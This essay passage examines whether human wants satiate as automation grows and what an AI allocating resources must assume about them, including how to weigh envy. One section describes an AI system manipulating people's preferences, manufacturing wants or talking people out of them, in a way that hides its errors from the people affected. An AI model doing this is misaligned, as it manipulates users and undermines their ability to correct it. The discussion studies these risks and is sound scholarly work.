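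He does not claim that workers' share of national income will rise, and he thinks the argument fits rich countries better than countries that make commodities for them. In *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope* (Lichtenberg 2026), Imas says the hopeful outcome also depends on how fast the change comes.

### What people pay to have what others can't

The experiments behind the argument are about exclusion. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, assume that a buyer values a good at

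v + α × (the most by which any excluded person's v exceeds hers)

where v is what the good is worth to a person for its own sake and α (alpha) is the strength of the wish to have what others can't. If nobody outside wants it more than she does, the second term is zero. Suppose a print is worth $4 to her and $7 to someone who can't buy it. With α = 0.5, she will pay $5.50.

In the first experiment, 118 people in groups of four, six or eight could buy a custom T-shirt out of $15 they had just earned. In some groups, the experimenter rolled a die to bar one, two or three people from buying. The median bid was $5 in those groups and $2.50 in the others, which is the doubling that Imas cites. The average bid was $1.69 higher. Three more experiments tested the same idea:

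| Participants | Item | Comparison | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 274, in a laboratory | One T-shirt at auction | Nobody barred, or some barred at random | Average $1.12 → $1.90 |
| 446, online | Art print | One other person at risk of exclusion, or three | Average $3.67 → $4.35 if the others wanted it at least as much; no rise if they wanted it less |
| 100, online | Art print | Everyone may buy, or a random 60 | Median $4 → $6 |

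The second row is the best evidence for the theory, because the number of people at risk of exclusion affected offers only when those people wanted the print at least as much as the buyer did. About half of the buyers in that condition offered more as exclusion grew, while 20% offered less. But the doubling came from the smallest laboratory study, and the later experiments with prints found smaller increases.

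Participants in the online studies were anonymous, so Imas and Madarász interpret the results as a private pleasure in having what others lack. This is hard to reconcile with Bottan and colleagues' finding that privately knowing that one earns more than others matters little or not at all. People may feel differently about a particular object than about their income. A buyer could also hang the print where guests would see it and tell them how few people were allowed to buy one.

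Imas bases his link to AI on a newer experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-made art. Imas thinks people see anything an AI made as reproducible, however few copies exist. His essay doesn't give the number of participants, and he described the result differently to Patel, saying that going from one copy to 500 greatly lowered the price of the human-made print but made no difference to the AI-made one. Whether exclusivity adds 21% or nothing to the value of AI-made art affects whether companies could sell exclusive goods without human makers, so the experiment needs a full report before anyone relies much on it.

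### Whether buyers pay for a human maker

People often say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same paintings as less beautiful, profound and valuable when they were labeled as AI-made. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

This preference didn't appear when buyers spent real money on computer games. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies with 1,025 Americans. Some participants designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others on its own. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of $0.37 to play a human-designed game instead of a plain version, and $0.47 to play an AI-designed one. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also fetched less than the AI's.

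Across the studies, AI-designed games had a price lead of 6.8 cents over human-designed games when buyers did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents when they did. The reported significance level implies a margin of error of about 6 cents on the difference between the two leads. The studies therefore can't rule out that a human label adds as much as about 7 cents, almost a fifth of the price of a human-designed game.

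A game is also an easy case for AI. The amateur designers had typed only about 60 words to the coding agent, buyers never met them, and anyone could copy the result. Still, the study is a good reason to discount survey answers about paying more. In research on creative goods described by Stanford's business school, Goldberg and Lam also conclude that AI output substitutes for human work.

### From an art print to an economy

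Imas's forecast is right only if people spend a larger share of their income on exclusive or human-made things as they get richer. None of these experiments tested whether the same buyer's spending changes this way as their income rises. If people at every income paid 50% more for exclusive prints, that alone would not make spending on prints grow faster than income. A buyer who pays more for a print has less to spend on other things.

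Exclusive goods don't have to create many jobs, either. Fashion companies already limit the supply of clothes that machines could produce in any quantity, and a company could do the same with goods made entirely by AI. Most of the jobs Imas has in mind also do not depend on exclusion. He told Fortune that artists and performers are "red herrings" and that people value a barista because they like dealing with other people. That may well be true, but an experiment with scarce prints cannot test it. Imas admitted to Patel, "We don't have any data." He proposes asking people what they would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and what they would pay if a person still did one part.

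The average person can also receive only so much human service. Lichtenberg summarises the argument as middle-class people coming to consume as wealthy people do now. But if everyone worked 30 hours a week in one-to-one services, the average person could receive only 30 hours a week, however rich the economy became. Not everyone could employ a hundred people full time, as a billionaire can. Beyond that point, extra spending on personal attention would raise its price without supplying any more of it. Teaching a class or singing to a crowd avoids this limit, but gives each person less individual attention.

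### New things for machines to make

Imas's evidence about whole economies comes mainly from what rich people buy today. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap is larger for eating out, entertainment and education. He also points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and art and spend much of their time seeking other people's attention.

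Trammell objects that rich people today can buy only what exists today. He told Patel to imagine an economist in Mongolia in 1400, who might have expected people to eventually have enough horses, yogurt and tents and then spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. In a reply to Imas, Trammell writes that the rich have probably devoted a larger share of their spending to human performance than the poor since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, but the overall share spent on it is still close to zero.

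We can see how much depends on new goods by returning to the formula in which each good gives utility c / (1 + c). Suppose people begin with one unit each of ten machine-made goods and one unit of singing. Machines then produce 100 times as much, while the amount of singing stays the same. If prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers, spending divides as follows:

| What the machines produce | Share of spending on singers |
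|---|---|
| Ten goods, at the start | 9% |
| 100 times as much of the same ten goods | 72% |
| Ten times as many kinds of goods, and ten times as much of each | 3% |
| 100 times as many kinds of goods, in the same amounts | 0.1% |

With the same growth in output, singing can become most of the economy or almost none of it. New human services would raise the share again, and Imas expects people to invent many new jobs. But we can't tell from data on today's rich households how quickly either list will grow.

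A new use can revive a want, as AI did for computing. The price of computing fell for decades as people put each extra chip to a less valuable use. Patel observed in June 2026 that the H100, a chip used for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips were available.

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (December 2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains that almost all economic studies of AI estimate how much it will raise productivity, and few address "what the higher productivity will be for". As an example of a study that starts from the supply side, she cites a set of scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, with growth of between 2.4% and 15.4% a year. She points out that electricity transformed the British economy but now makes up only about 2% of it, and expects AI's share to shrink in the same way while value moves to human relationships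 and handmade goods.

The history of electricity supports the first half of that forecast better than the second. When electricity became cheaper, people used much of the money they saved to buy machines that run on it, such as refrigerators and computers, as Trammell would expect.

Tastes could change as well. People who now want a human therapist might come to prefer an AI as they get used to it. Imas suggested that evolution would preserve the preference for people, since those who have it are more likely to find partners and have children. But natural selection takes many generations, so it could hardly stop a change in taste that happened within a few decades.

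### Capital, influence and land

Even if most people came to prefer human services, a few very rich people who wanted other things could determine where most spending went. Trammell argued that anyone who always wants more capital will save more and eventually own most of the wealth. Suppose two people start equally rich. One reinvests enough that her fortune grows by 8% a year, while the other spends more and his grows by 3%. After a century, she owns 99% of their combined wealth. If she wants only more robots or data centres, almost none of the spending from their combined wealth goes to human performers.

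Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for data centres, instead of spending it. But the shares also give him control of the company, so keeping them doesn't prove an endless want for capital. Imas replied that rich people have usually sought wealth to win admiration, and have eventually spent it on things like libraries. Trammell thinks fortunes dissipated partly because their owners died and left them to heirs or foundations, which might not happen if people could live much longer.

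Some people may also want wealth to shape politics, philosophy or religion. Trammell described this as an arms race, and it could use up far more wealth than competition for bigger houses. If two billionaires with opposite views both double their spending on persuasion, neither may gain any influence, but each would lose some by stopping while the other continued. Unlike a person working longer hours to keep up with neighbours, they would not run out of time, because machines could do the persuading.

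Land may also take much of the money that Imas expects to go to people. He acknowledges that land, energy and computing power could absorb a great deal of income. Patel doubts that homes will stay as important, because much of their value comes from being near other people, which may matter less once machines do the work. But sea views would stay just as scarce, while workers who lose their jobs to AI would add to the supply of human attention.

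## What an AI serving human preferences must assume about wants

Economists can wait to see what people buy once machines make almost everything. An AI that allocates resources on people's behalf has to act on some view of what more would be worth to them before anyone knows. Suppose a government uses such a system to divide the output of an automated economy among its citizens. The system works in four steps:

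1. It collects evidence of what people want from their choices, their statements and their reports of how happy they are.
2. It fits a model of each person's wants to this evidence and extends the model to incomes that nobody has had yet.
3. It adds up the benefits to different people.
4. It allocates resources so as to make the total as large as possible.

The designers must make assumptions about satiation at each of the first three steps, and the allocation depends on those assumptions. The allocation can then change what people want, which changes the evidence for the next round.

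### Reading wants from behaviour

In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell treats almost everything people do, including their choices, requests and inaction, as evidence of their preferences. Engineers can use inverse reinforcement learning to work backwards from this behaviour to a reward function, a formula for how much a person values each situation and action.

The method goes wrong if it treats people's mistakes as wishes. Russell's example is a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. The same machine would conclude that people want whatever they buy, even if they regularly misjudge what they will enjoy.

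Even flawless choices would not show whether a person's wants satiate, because many reward functions predict the same behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, but her purchases also fit a reward function under which she values only buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, without further assumptions, no amount of behavioural data removes this kind of ambiguity. To learn whether she had enough apples, an AI would at least have to see how many she takes when they are free.

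Choices also reveal little about how strongly people want things. Many systems assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip:

probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(β × utility)

Here β (beta) measures how reliably a person chooses what is best for her. Suppose a woman picks a larger flat over a smaller one 73% of the time. The formula then implies that β times the difference in utility is 1. The extra space could be worth 1 to her, with a β of 1, or it could be worth 10 and she chooses carelessly, with a β of 0.1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, notes more generally that a rescaled reward can fit the data equally well if the noise in people's choices is rescaled with it.

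Happiness reports are another source of evidence about wants, but they can contradict people's choices. If a man keeps asking for more while his life rating stays at 7, his requests suggest that his wants are endless, but his ratings suggest that he had enough long ago. His life may also have improved a lot without changing his rating, if his standards have risen.

Clicks and viewing time are easier to collect, but they can also mislead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose time on a platform doesn't match what she gains from it. She can teach the algorithm what she values by leaving things she is tempted to watch, but the effort is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead.

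### Two curves that agree about today

Suppose the designers settle on life ratings anyway. They start with a typical person who earns $40,000 and rates her life 7, and use the slope of 0.4 from the worldwide data. One model is the log line:

rating = 7 + 0.4 × ln x

where x is her income as a multiple of $40,000. Another model has the same slope at $40,000 but a ceiling of 7.8:

rating = 6.2 + 1.6 × x / (1 + x)

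| Income | Log line | Bounded curve |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 6.45 | 6.52 |
| $20,000 | 6.72 | 6.73 |
| $40,000 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| $80,000 | 7.28 | 7.27 |
| $160,000 | 7.55 | 7.48 |
| $4 million | 8.84 | 7.78 |
| Gain from doubling $4 million | 0.28 | 0.008 |

Between $10,000 and $160,000, the models never differ by more than 0.08 points, while individual ratings vary by about two points. A very large survey could detect a gap that small, but it couldn't easily show whether the shape of the curve was responsible, because rich and poor people also differ in health, temperament and how they use the scale.

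At a hundred times today's income, the bounded curve has almost reached its ceiling, and an extra dollar is worth about 25 times as much on the log line as on the bounded curve. Neither model allows for goods that nobody has invented yet. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a similar worry about inverse reinforcement learning, which is that once an AI changes people's surroundings, it is relying on how they behaved "in a world that no longer exists".

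Some decisions are the same whichever curve the system uses. A dollar does more good for someone on $10,000 than for someone on $4 million, by a factor of 400 on the log line and about 6,500 on the bounded curve, so the system would give it to the poorer person either way. The choice of curve starts to matter when nobody is poor any more and the system has to decide, for instance, whether to build more factories or leave the land as forest.

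### Dividing 1,000 units between two people

The usual argument for adding up benefits comes from the economist John Harsanyi. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, he assumed that the individuals and the system all obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. It must then maximize a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

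Here U₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is the weight it gets. Harsanyi argued separately that everyone's weight should be equal.

Suppose the system has 1,000 units of resources to divide between two people, A and B. B has linear preferences and gets a benefit of 0.01 from every unit, however many he has. A's benefit from x units is

1 − e^(−x/10)

which approaches a ceiling of 1. Her next unit is worth 0.1 × e^(−x/10). This starts at 0.1, ten times what a unit is worth to B, and falls to 0.01 when x = 10 × ln 10, or about 23. To maximize the sum, the system gives A 23 units and B the other 977.

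If A's benefit is ln x instead, her next unit is worth 1/x, which falls to 0.01 at 100 units, so she gets 100 and B gets 900. A is still far from satiated. Another 100 units would add 0.69 to her benefit, but would reduce B's by 1.

If the total grows to a million units, A still gets 23 or 100 and B gets the rest. If there are only 20 units, A gets them all. So B, whose preferences are linear, goes from getting nothing to getting almost everything as the total grows.

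The philosopher Robert Nozick described an extreme version of this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much more from resources than other people lose that maximizing total utility means sacrificing everyone else to it. B is a much milder case, since he gets only a tenth as much from any unit as A gets from her first. He still ends up with nearly everything because the benefit he gets from each additional unit never falls.

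The result also depends on the scale for B's utility:

| B's benefit per unit | A's share if her benefit is 1 − e^(−x/10) | A's share if her benefit is ln x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |

B would make the same choices in every row, because multiplying all his utilities by ten doesn't change which option he prefers. Equal weights mean nothing until the designers have put both people on a common scale, which they can't get from choices alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are reasonable, such as that one person's severe illness clearly matters more than another's inconvenience at wearing a mask. But they argue that each comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory cannot supply.

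One common fix is to rescale everyone's utility to run from 0, for getting nothing, to 1, for getting everything. With a total of 1,000 units, B then gains 0.001 utility per unit, and A, whose utility is bounded, gets 46 units. With a million units, A gets 115, so B still gets almost everything.

People would also have a reason to exaggerate. If A could persuade the system that every unit was worth 0.02 to her, no matter how many she already had, she would get all 1,000.

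### When easily filled wants make trade possible

People could instead start with their own shares and trade. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse give an example in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. In it, most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each group would then get almost the best future it could hope for.

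A and B can make a similar deal. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of them gets all 1,000 units. A, whose benefit is bounded, has an expected benefit of 0.5 because she will have either everything she wants or nothing. B has an expected benefit of 5. If they agree to replace the toss with a fixed split of 60 units for A and 940 for B, her benefit rises to 0.998 and his to 9.4.

Now suppose A also has linear preferences, with a benefit of 0.01 per unit. The coin toss gives each of them an expected benefit of 5. Any certain division gives them the same total of 10, so one can gain only if the other loses.

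MacAskill and Moorhouse mention one solution, which is to use resources in ways that satisfy both sides. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a society that is both blissful and wise. But they doubt this will often work when each side wants every unit of resources used in the way it considers best. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods, for example, would find few uses that satisfy both, even if the groups seem alike to outsiders.

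They expect linear preferences to become more common as people get richer. Once people have satisfied the wants that fill up quickly, they turn to the ones that don't. Suppose A's benefit has a small linear part:

1 − e^(−x/10) + 0.0001x

When she has 10 units, the linear part contributes 0.001 of the total 0.633, so a system observing her would probably conclude that she is easy to satisfy. When she has a million units, the linear part contributes 100 of the total 101. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a bargain made early could give people like her most of what they want with little sacrifice, while one made after they are rich could not.

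MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that selfish wants can be linear too, which weakens some people's hope that these slow-filling wants will be generous ones and that abundance will turn the rich into philanthropists. Someone might want twice as many years of bliss, or more shrines to herself. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill adds the wish to collect galaxies "like stamps". The essay also estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their $16 trillion and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This is weak evidence about people who might be a million times richer, but it doesn't suggest that billionaires have run out of selfish wants.

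### Wants that the system creates

So far A and B have had fixed wants. In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith imagined a man attacked each morning by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If he did nothing to create the demons, we should admire the effort to supply the goods. But if he created them himself, and satisfying his passion drives them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether the answer is "more goods or fewer demons".

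Galbraith thought modern production creates the wants it satisfies, through advertising and through people's wish for what their neighbours have bought. He called this the dependence effect, and concluded that economists can no longer assume that people are better off when they produce more.

In *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961), his reply to Galbraith, Friedrich Hayek defended learned wants, such as the taste for literature. He thought people's innate wants were probably confined to food, shelter and sex, so Galbraith's argument would condemn nearly all of culture. Hayek also denied that any one producer can determine what people want, since rival producers and other consumers influence them too. But he conceded that if a producer could do so, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

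The concession matters more for AI than it did for breakfast cereal advertising. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that when people shop by talking to an AI, the model that answers their questions also chooses which products to highlight and how to describe them. An assistant that someone talks to all day could learn far more about what persuades her than an advertiser with a thirty-second slot could. Competition between assistants would restore some of the protection that Hayek relied on, but that protection would be missing if a single system allocated goods for everybody.

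Whether an AI system inflates or shrinks people's wants depends on its goal. Suppose a woman wants ten things and has six of them. A system rewarded for sales gains if it persuades her to want four more. A system rewarded for the share of her wants that are satisfied can raise that share from 60% to 100% by supplying the missing four or by talking her out of them. Russell warns that a machine may gradually mold people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and compares this to the way propaganda has helped people accept those in power.

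In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether AI can leave people wanting something they enjoy less and less. They asked 2,028 British adults to chat with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming experiences of their own and showing personal interest, while others were cold and formal.

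On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew slightly over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

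The warm versions' lead shrank partly because people came to like the cold versions more, and sadness rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. Companionship also isn't a material good. Still, a system trained on people's first impressions would have overestimated how much they would like the warm versions after a month. If it had also assumed that people benefited from whatever they wanted more of, it would have given them more of something that did them no measurable good.

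*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that most methods of training AI to follow preferences treat those preferences as fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift its users' preferences and beliefs, and on how far it may set their short-term wants against their longer-term values. A strict limit would stop an assistant from instilling wants as Galbraith's demons do, but it might also stop the assistant from introducing someone to Jane Austen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones. One partial test is whether the person would still welcome the change if she knew how the system caused it and what the system stood to gain.

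### Which mistake would be worse

If the system wrongly assumes that people have had enough, it will stop supplying things that would have helped them. In 1836 it might have concluded that Nathan Rothschild had everything money could buy and seen no reason to fund the research that led to antibiotics. It would also be paternalistic to overrule people who say they want more based on a curve that nobody has tested at their income.

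If an AI wrongly assumes that wants are endless, it will spend land, energy and labour on things that add almost nothing to people's lives, and it may keep demand going by creating new wants. It may also take too much risk for the sake of growth. In Jones's model, the society with log utility accepted a far higher risk of extinction than the one with η = 2.

People can correct some of these mistakes more easily than others. When the system stops too early, people complain that they can't get what they ask for. When it manufactures wants, they ask for more, and their requests look like proof that it was right. A system that talks people out of their wants also prevents the complaints that would reveal its mistake. I therefore think the power to change what people request and complain about is more dangerous than a wrong guess about satiation.

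It also matters whether people can make up for the mistake later. They can open a mine next year if they turn out to need the metal, but they can't restore a species that died out when the mine opened. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when someone dies waiting for a drug.

### Staying uncertain, following a role or settling for enough

Russell proposes building machines that are never certain what people want. He describes the relationship between a person and such a machine as an assistance game, in which the machine has to satisfy her preferences without knowing them. It starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have and updates these probabilities as she acts, speaks or asks it to stop. Such a machine has no reason to prevent her from switching it off. It will generally avoid changing things whose value to her it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing about her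 preferences, it will try to give her more options.

However, a machine that is uncertain whether wants satiate can still behave almost as if they were endless, if it maximizes expected value. Even if it gives the log line a probability of only 5% and the bounded curve 95%, the log line supplies more than half of the expected value of another dollar to the woman on $4 million a year, because a dollar is worth so much more to her if the log line is right. Even a 0.1% chance that an extra dollar is worth as much to her as it was at $40,000 would add more to that expected value than both curves together.

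Russell notes that averaging is a mistake when the machine can still learn more about what people want. The machine could instead raise incomes gradually, keep some resources in reserve and watch what people do with the extra money. But if its designers took the textbook axiom to mean that people always want more goods, and gave satiation a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability.

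*The Specification Trap* objects that a machine uncertain about a person's utility function still assumes that she has one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people often don't have one. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better without finding them equally good. People's preferences also change over time and with the company they keep, so it is unclear which ones a machine should serve.

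"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that preferences are the wrong target for AI. It proposes that each system follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant would admit what it doesn't know, avoid assuming that a user's preferences in one situation apply in another, and leave hard choices to the user. If a woman on $4 million asked for a third house, the assistant wouldn't need to know the shape of her utility curve. It could mention that she rarely visits her second house, and then help her buy the third.

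This account of how to serve one person is convincing, but it gives less guidance on how to divide resources among many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea of a single AI that maximizes everyone's combined preferences. They think the calculation would be intractable, no developer would have an incentive to build an impartial system, and whoever controlled such a system would have too much power. They prefer many systems that follow agreed norms. But if those systems run the economy, the norms will have to determine who owns the robots and the land, and the people negotiating them will disagree about how much anyone needs.

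In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) would instead ask how much is enough. They draw on post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. They want AI to satisfice, meaning it would meet several needs at once, such as health and education, without breaching environmental limits or pushing any single goal to an extreme. Communities would decide democratically what counts as enough, a practice the paper calls collective self-limitation.

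On this view, B's endless appetite gives him no claim on A's share, and the designers don't need to measure both people's benefits on a common scale. But O'Neill and colleagues also hold that extra income does little for well-being once people have met their needs. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because people rate their lives higher as income rises well beyond any ordinary idea of need. A majority that decided what was enough could also forbid things that only a minority cares about. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this danger about collective decisions in general.

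A guaranteed minimum is easier to defend than a limit on what people may have. Suppose an economy has a million units and 1,000 people like the bounded A. Giving each of them 60 units provides 99.8% of the benefit they could get from resources. It uses 6% of the total and leaves 94% for people like B. But the minimum is generous only if the designers were right that there is a limit to how much these people can benefit. If their benefit is instead ln x, raising them from 60 units to an equal share of 1,000 would add another 2.8 to each person's benefit.

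## How an AI should treat the wish to be ahead of others

Even if an AI gave every citizen a generous minimum, some people would still be unhappy because they want more than their neighbours have. No allocation can satisfy that want for everybody, since two neighbours can't each have more than the other.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines a robot that tries to maximize the combined utility of two people, Alice and Bob. He starts with intrinsic well-being, the things that are good for a person regardless of how others are doing, such as warmth, food and safety. Alice may also care about Bob, so that his well-being adds to her happiness. Or she may have negative altruism, meaning that she gains when Bob becomes worse off, even if nothing in her own life improves.

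Russell thinks envy and pride are much more common forms of negative altruism than sadism. Envy makes Alice unhappy when Bob is doing better than she is, and pride makes her happy when he is doing worse. Russell retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children. When Sachs offered his sympathy, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

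### What happens when the system adds up envy

Let a be Alice's intrinsic well-being and b be Bob's. In a note, Russell gives a formula that he calls somewhat oversimplified:

Alice's utility = a + C × b − E × (b − a) + P × (a − b)

Here C measures how much she cares about Bob, E is her envy and P is her pride. Collecting the terms gives

Alice's utility = (1 + E + P) × a + (C − E − P) × b

Envy and pride have the same effect in this formula, so only their total matters. If the total is larger than C, Alice gains whenever Bob loses.

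Bob's utility has the same form with a and b swapped. When the system adds the two utilities, Alice's well-being gets a weight of

1 + (Alice's E + P) + (Bob's C) − (Bob's E + P)

If Alice and Bob have the same coefficients, envy and pride cancel, and each person's well-being gets a weight of 1 + C. The system would then treat two equally envious people the same way as two people who felt no envy.

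A problem arises when one of them is more envious than the other. Suppose C is 0.2 for both, but only Alice has envy or pride, with E + P = 0.4. Her well-being gets a weight of 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6, and Bob's gets 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. If well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, the system divides resources in proportion to these weights, so out of 90 units Alice gets 60 and Bob gets 30.

Bob does even worse if he has several neighbours like Alice. Each of them takes 0.2 off the weight on his well-being. With five, the weight is zero, and with six it is negative. The system could then raise the total by destroying some of Bob's possessions, even if nobody else had any use for them.

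Russell's formula includes envy even when Alice is ahead, which is odd. Wirt (2026), in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior*, criticises the economists Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson for similarly including "advantageous envy" in their model. He argues that people feel envy only when they see themselves as inferior. On that view, E should apply only when Alice is behind and P only when she is ahead.

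With this correction, the system stops favouring Alice once she draws level if her 0.4 is all envy, so each of them gets 45 units, but she still gets 60 if it is all pride. Her envy can still harm Bob if he needs more than she does, for instance because he is ill, since the system would hold back some of his extra share to spare her feelings.

### Counting envy like any other want

One reason to count envy in full is that the AI would not have to decide which wants are good enough to satisfy. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) held that the final test of what is good for a person can only be that person's own preferences, which he called the principle of preference autonomy.

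The philosophers R. M. Hare and J. J. C. Smart counted every satisfaction, even a sadist's, when adding up welfare, according to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000). Smart thought sadism repels us because sadists do harm, and the sum already includes their victims' suffering. Hare conceded that if Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh all the suffering this caused, the sum would favour the Nazis. But he thought no real Nazi's desire had been that strong, and that such far-fetched cases are a poor test of a moral theory.

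Chang replies that the desires need not be fantastically strong if there are enough persecutors for each victim. Bob's six neighbours are a small version of the same problem. Hare's defence is also weaker for envy than for genocide, because an envious neighbourhood is a realistic case. Economists have designed games to study such motives. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments, including money-burning games, in which people can make others worse off at a cost to themselves.

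### Leaving it out

Harsanyi did not count every preference. He first replaced people's actual preferences with those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Some people would presumably still envy their neighbours, so he also excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that our duty to help people get what they want comes from goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards Alice can't oblige anyone to help her hurt Bob out of malice. Alice still belongs to the moral community, but Harsanyi leaves out her hostile preferences.

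The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, which are about a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. In an example that Chang quotes, a white applicant may favour a law school that excludes black people because the policy improves his own chances, or because he despises black people. Dworkin would count the first preference but not the second. He argued that otherwise a person's prospects would depend partly on how much other people respected or liked her.

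Dworkin's rule excludes kindness as well as envy. The table compares the rule with the alternatives in two cases: the envious Alice, and a kind Alice who cares about Bob (C = 0.4) but he doesn't care about her.

| What the system counts | Weights if Alice is envious (Alice, Bob) | Weights if Alice is kind (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.6, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.4 |
| Everything except envy and pride | 1.2, 1.2 | 1.0, 1.4 |
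| Only what people want for themselves | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the system counts kindness, Alice gets less than Bob because she is kinder. Russell points out that in this model the kinder person would be at peace with the result, like a parent who gives up sleep for a newborn. The result seems less fair between strangers, and it would give people a reason to hide their kindness from the system. Harsanyi eventually came to agree with Dworkin, writing in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that society's utility function should leave out all external preferences.

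The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this undercounts the people who hold such preferences. Chang accepts Dworkin's distinction but thinks Dworkin takes it too far by also excluding wants about a person's own life that come from her moral views. For example, some environmentalists get satisfaction from recycling because of their convictions. If the system ignored that satisfaction, it would count much of their effort as waste and try to make them recycle less.

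Russell stated his view more strongly in a talk than in the book. A slide in the talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, lists "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". In the book, he thinks it reasonable for designers to act cautiously against sadism and malice, but he only raises the possibility of giving "little or no weight" to pride and envy, and then describes the difficulties.

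Removing envy is difficult because envy and caring have opposite effects on a person's choices, so the system may not be able to separate them. Suppose one Alice cares a lot about Bob (C = 0.5) but is also envious (E + P = 0.2). She puts a weight of 1.2 on her own well-being and 0.3 on Bob's. Another Alice cares less (C = 0.25) and has no envy, so her weights are 1 and 0.25. Both value their own well-being four times as much as Bob's, so they would make the same choices. But if the system removed envy, it would treat the first Alice as caring twice as much about Bob as the second does, and would give Bob more on her behalf.

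If people feel envy only when they have less than someone else, as Wirt argues, the first Alice might reveal her envy by becoming more generous once she had overtaken Bob. However, someone who objects to inequality on principle might do the same.

### Wants that look like envy

Harsanyi wrote that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, but he did not offer one. Without such a theory, a system that excludes envy from the preferences it serves could easily exclude legitimate interests too.

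Suppose a nurse learns that a colleague in the same job earns $5,000 more than she does, and she asks the hospital to pay them equally, even if that means cutting his salary. She may be objecting to the rule that sets their pay, but a system that filtered out any wish for others to have less would ignore her. A reasonable test is whether she would also object if the rule favoured her, although few people ever face the reversed case, and an envious person can usually find a principle that suits her. When in doubt, the system should hear the complaint, because someone whose complaint is dismissed as envy may have no other way to report an injustice, and the system can investigate how the hospital sets pay without committing itself to cutting anyone's salary.

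Envy is not always hostile. Philosophers disagree about whether it has to include a wish that the rival lose what he has, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and *The Value of Envy* argues that the wholly negative view of envy rests on an incomplete understanding of it. A pianist who envies her friend's technique may practise harder until she can play as well as he does. The system has no reason to discount that ambition, though it should discount a wish that he would break his wrist.

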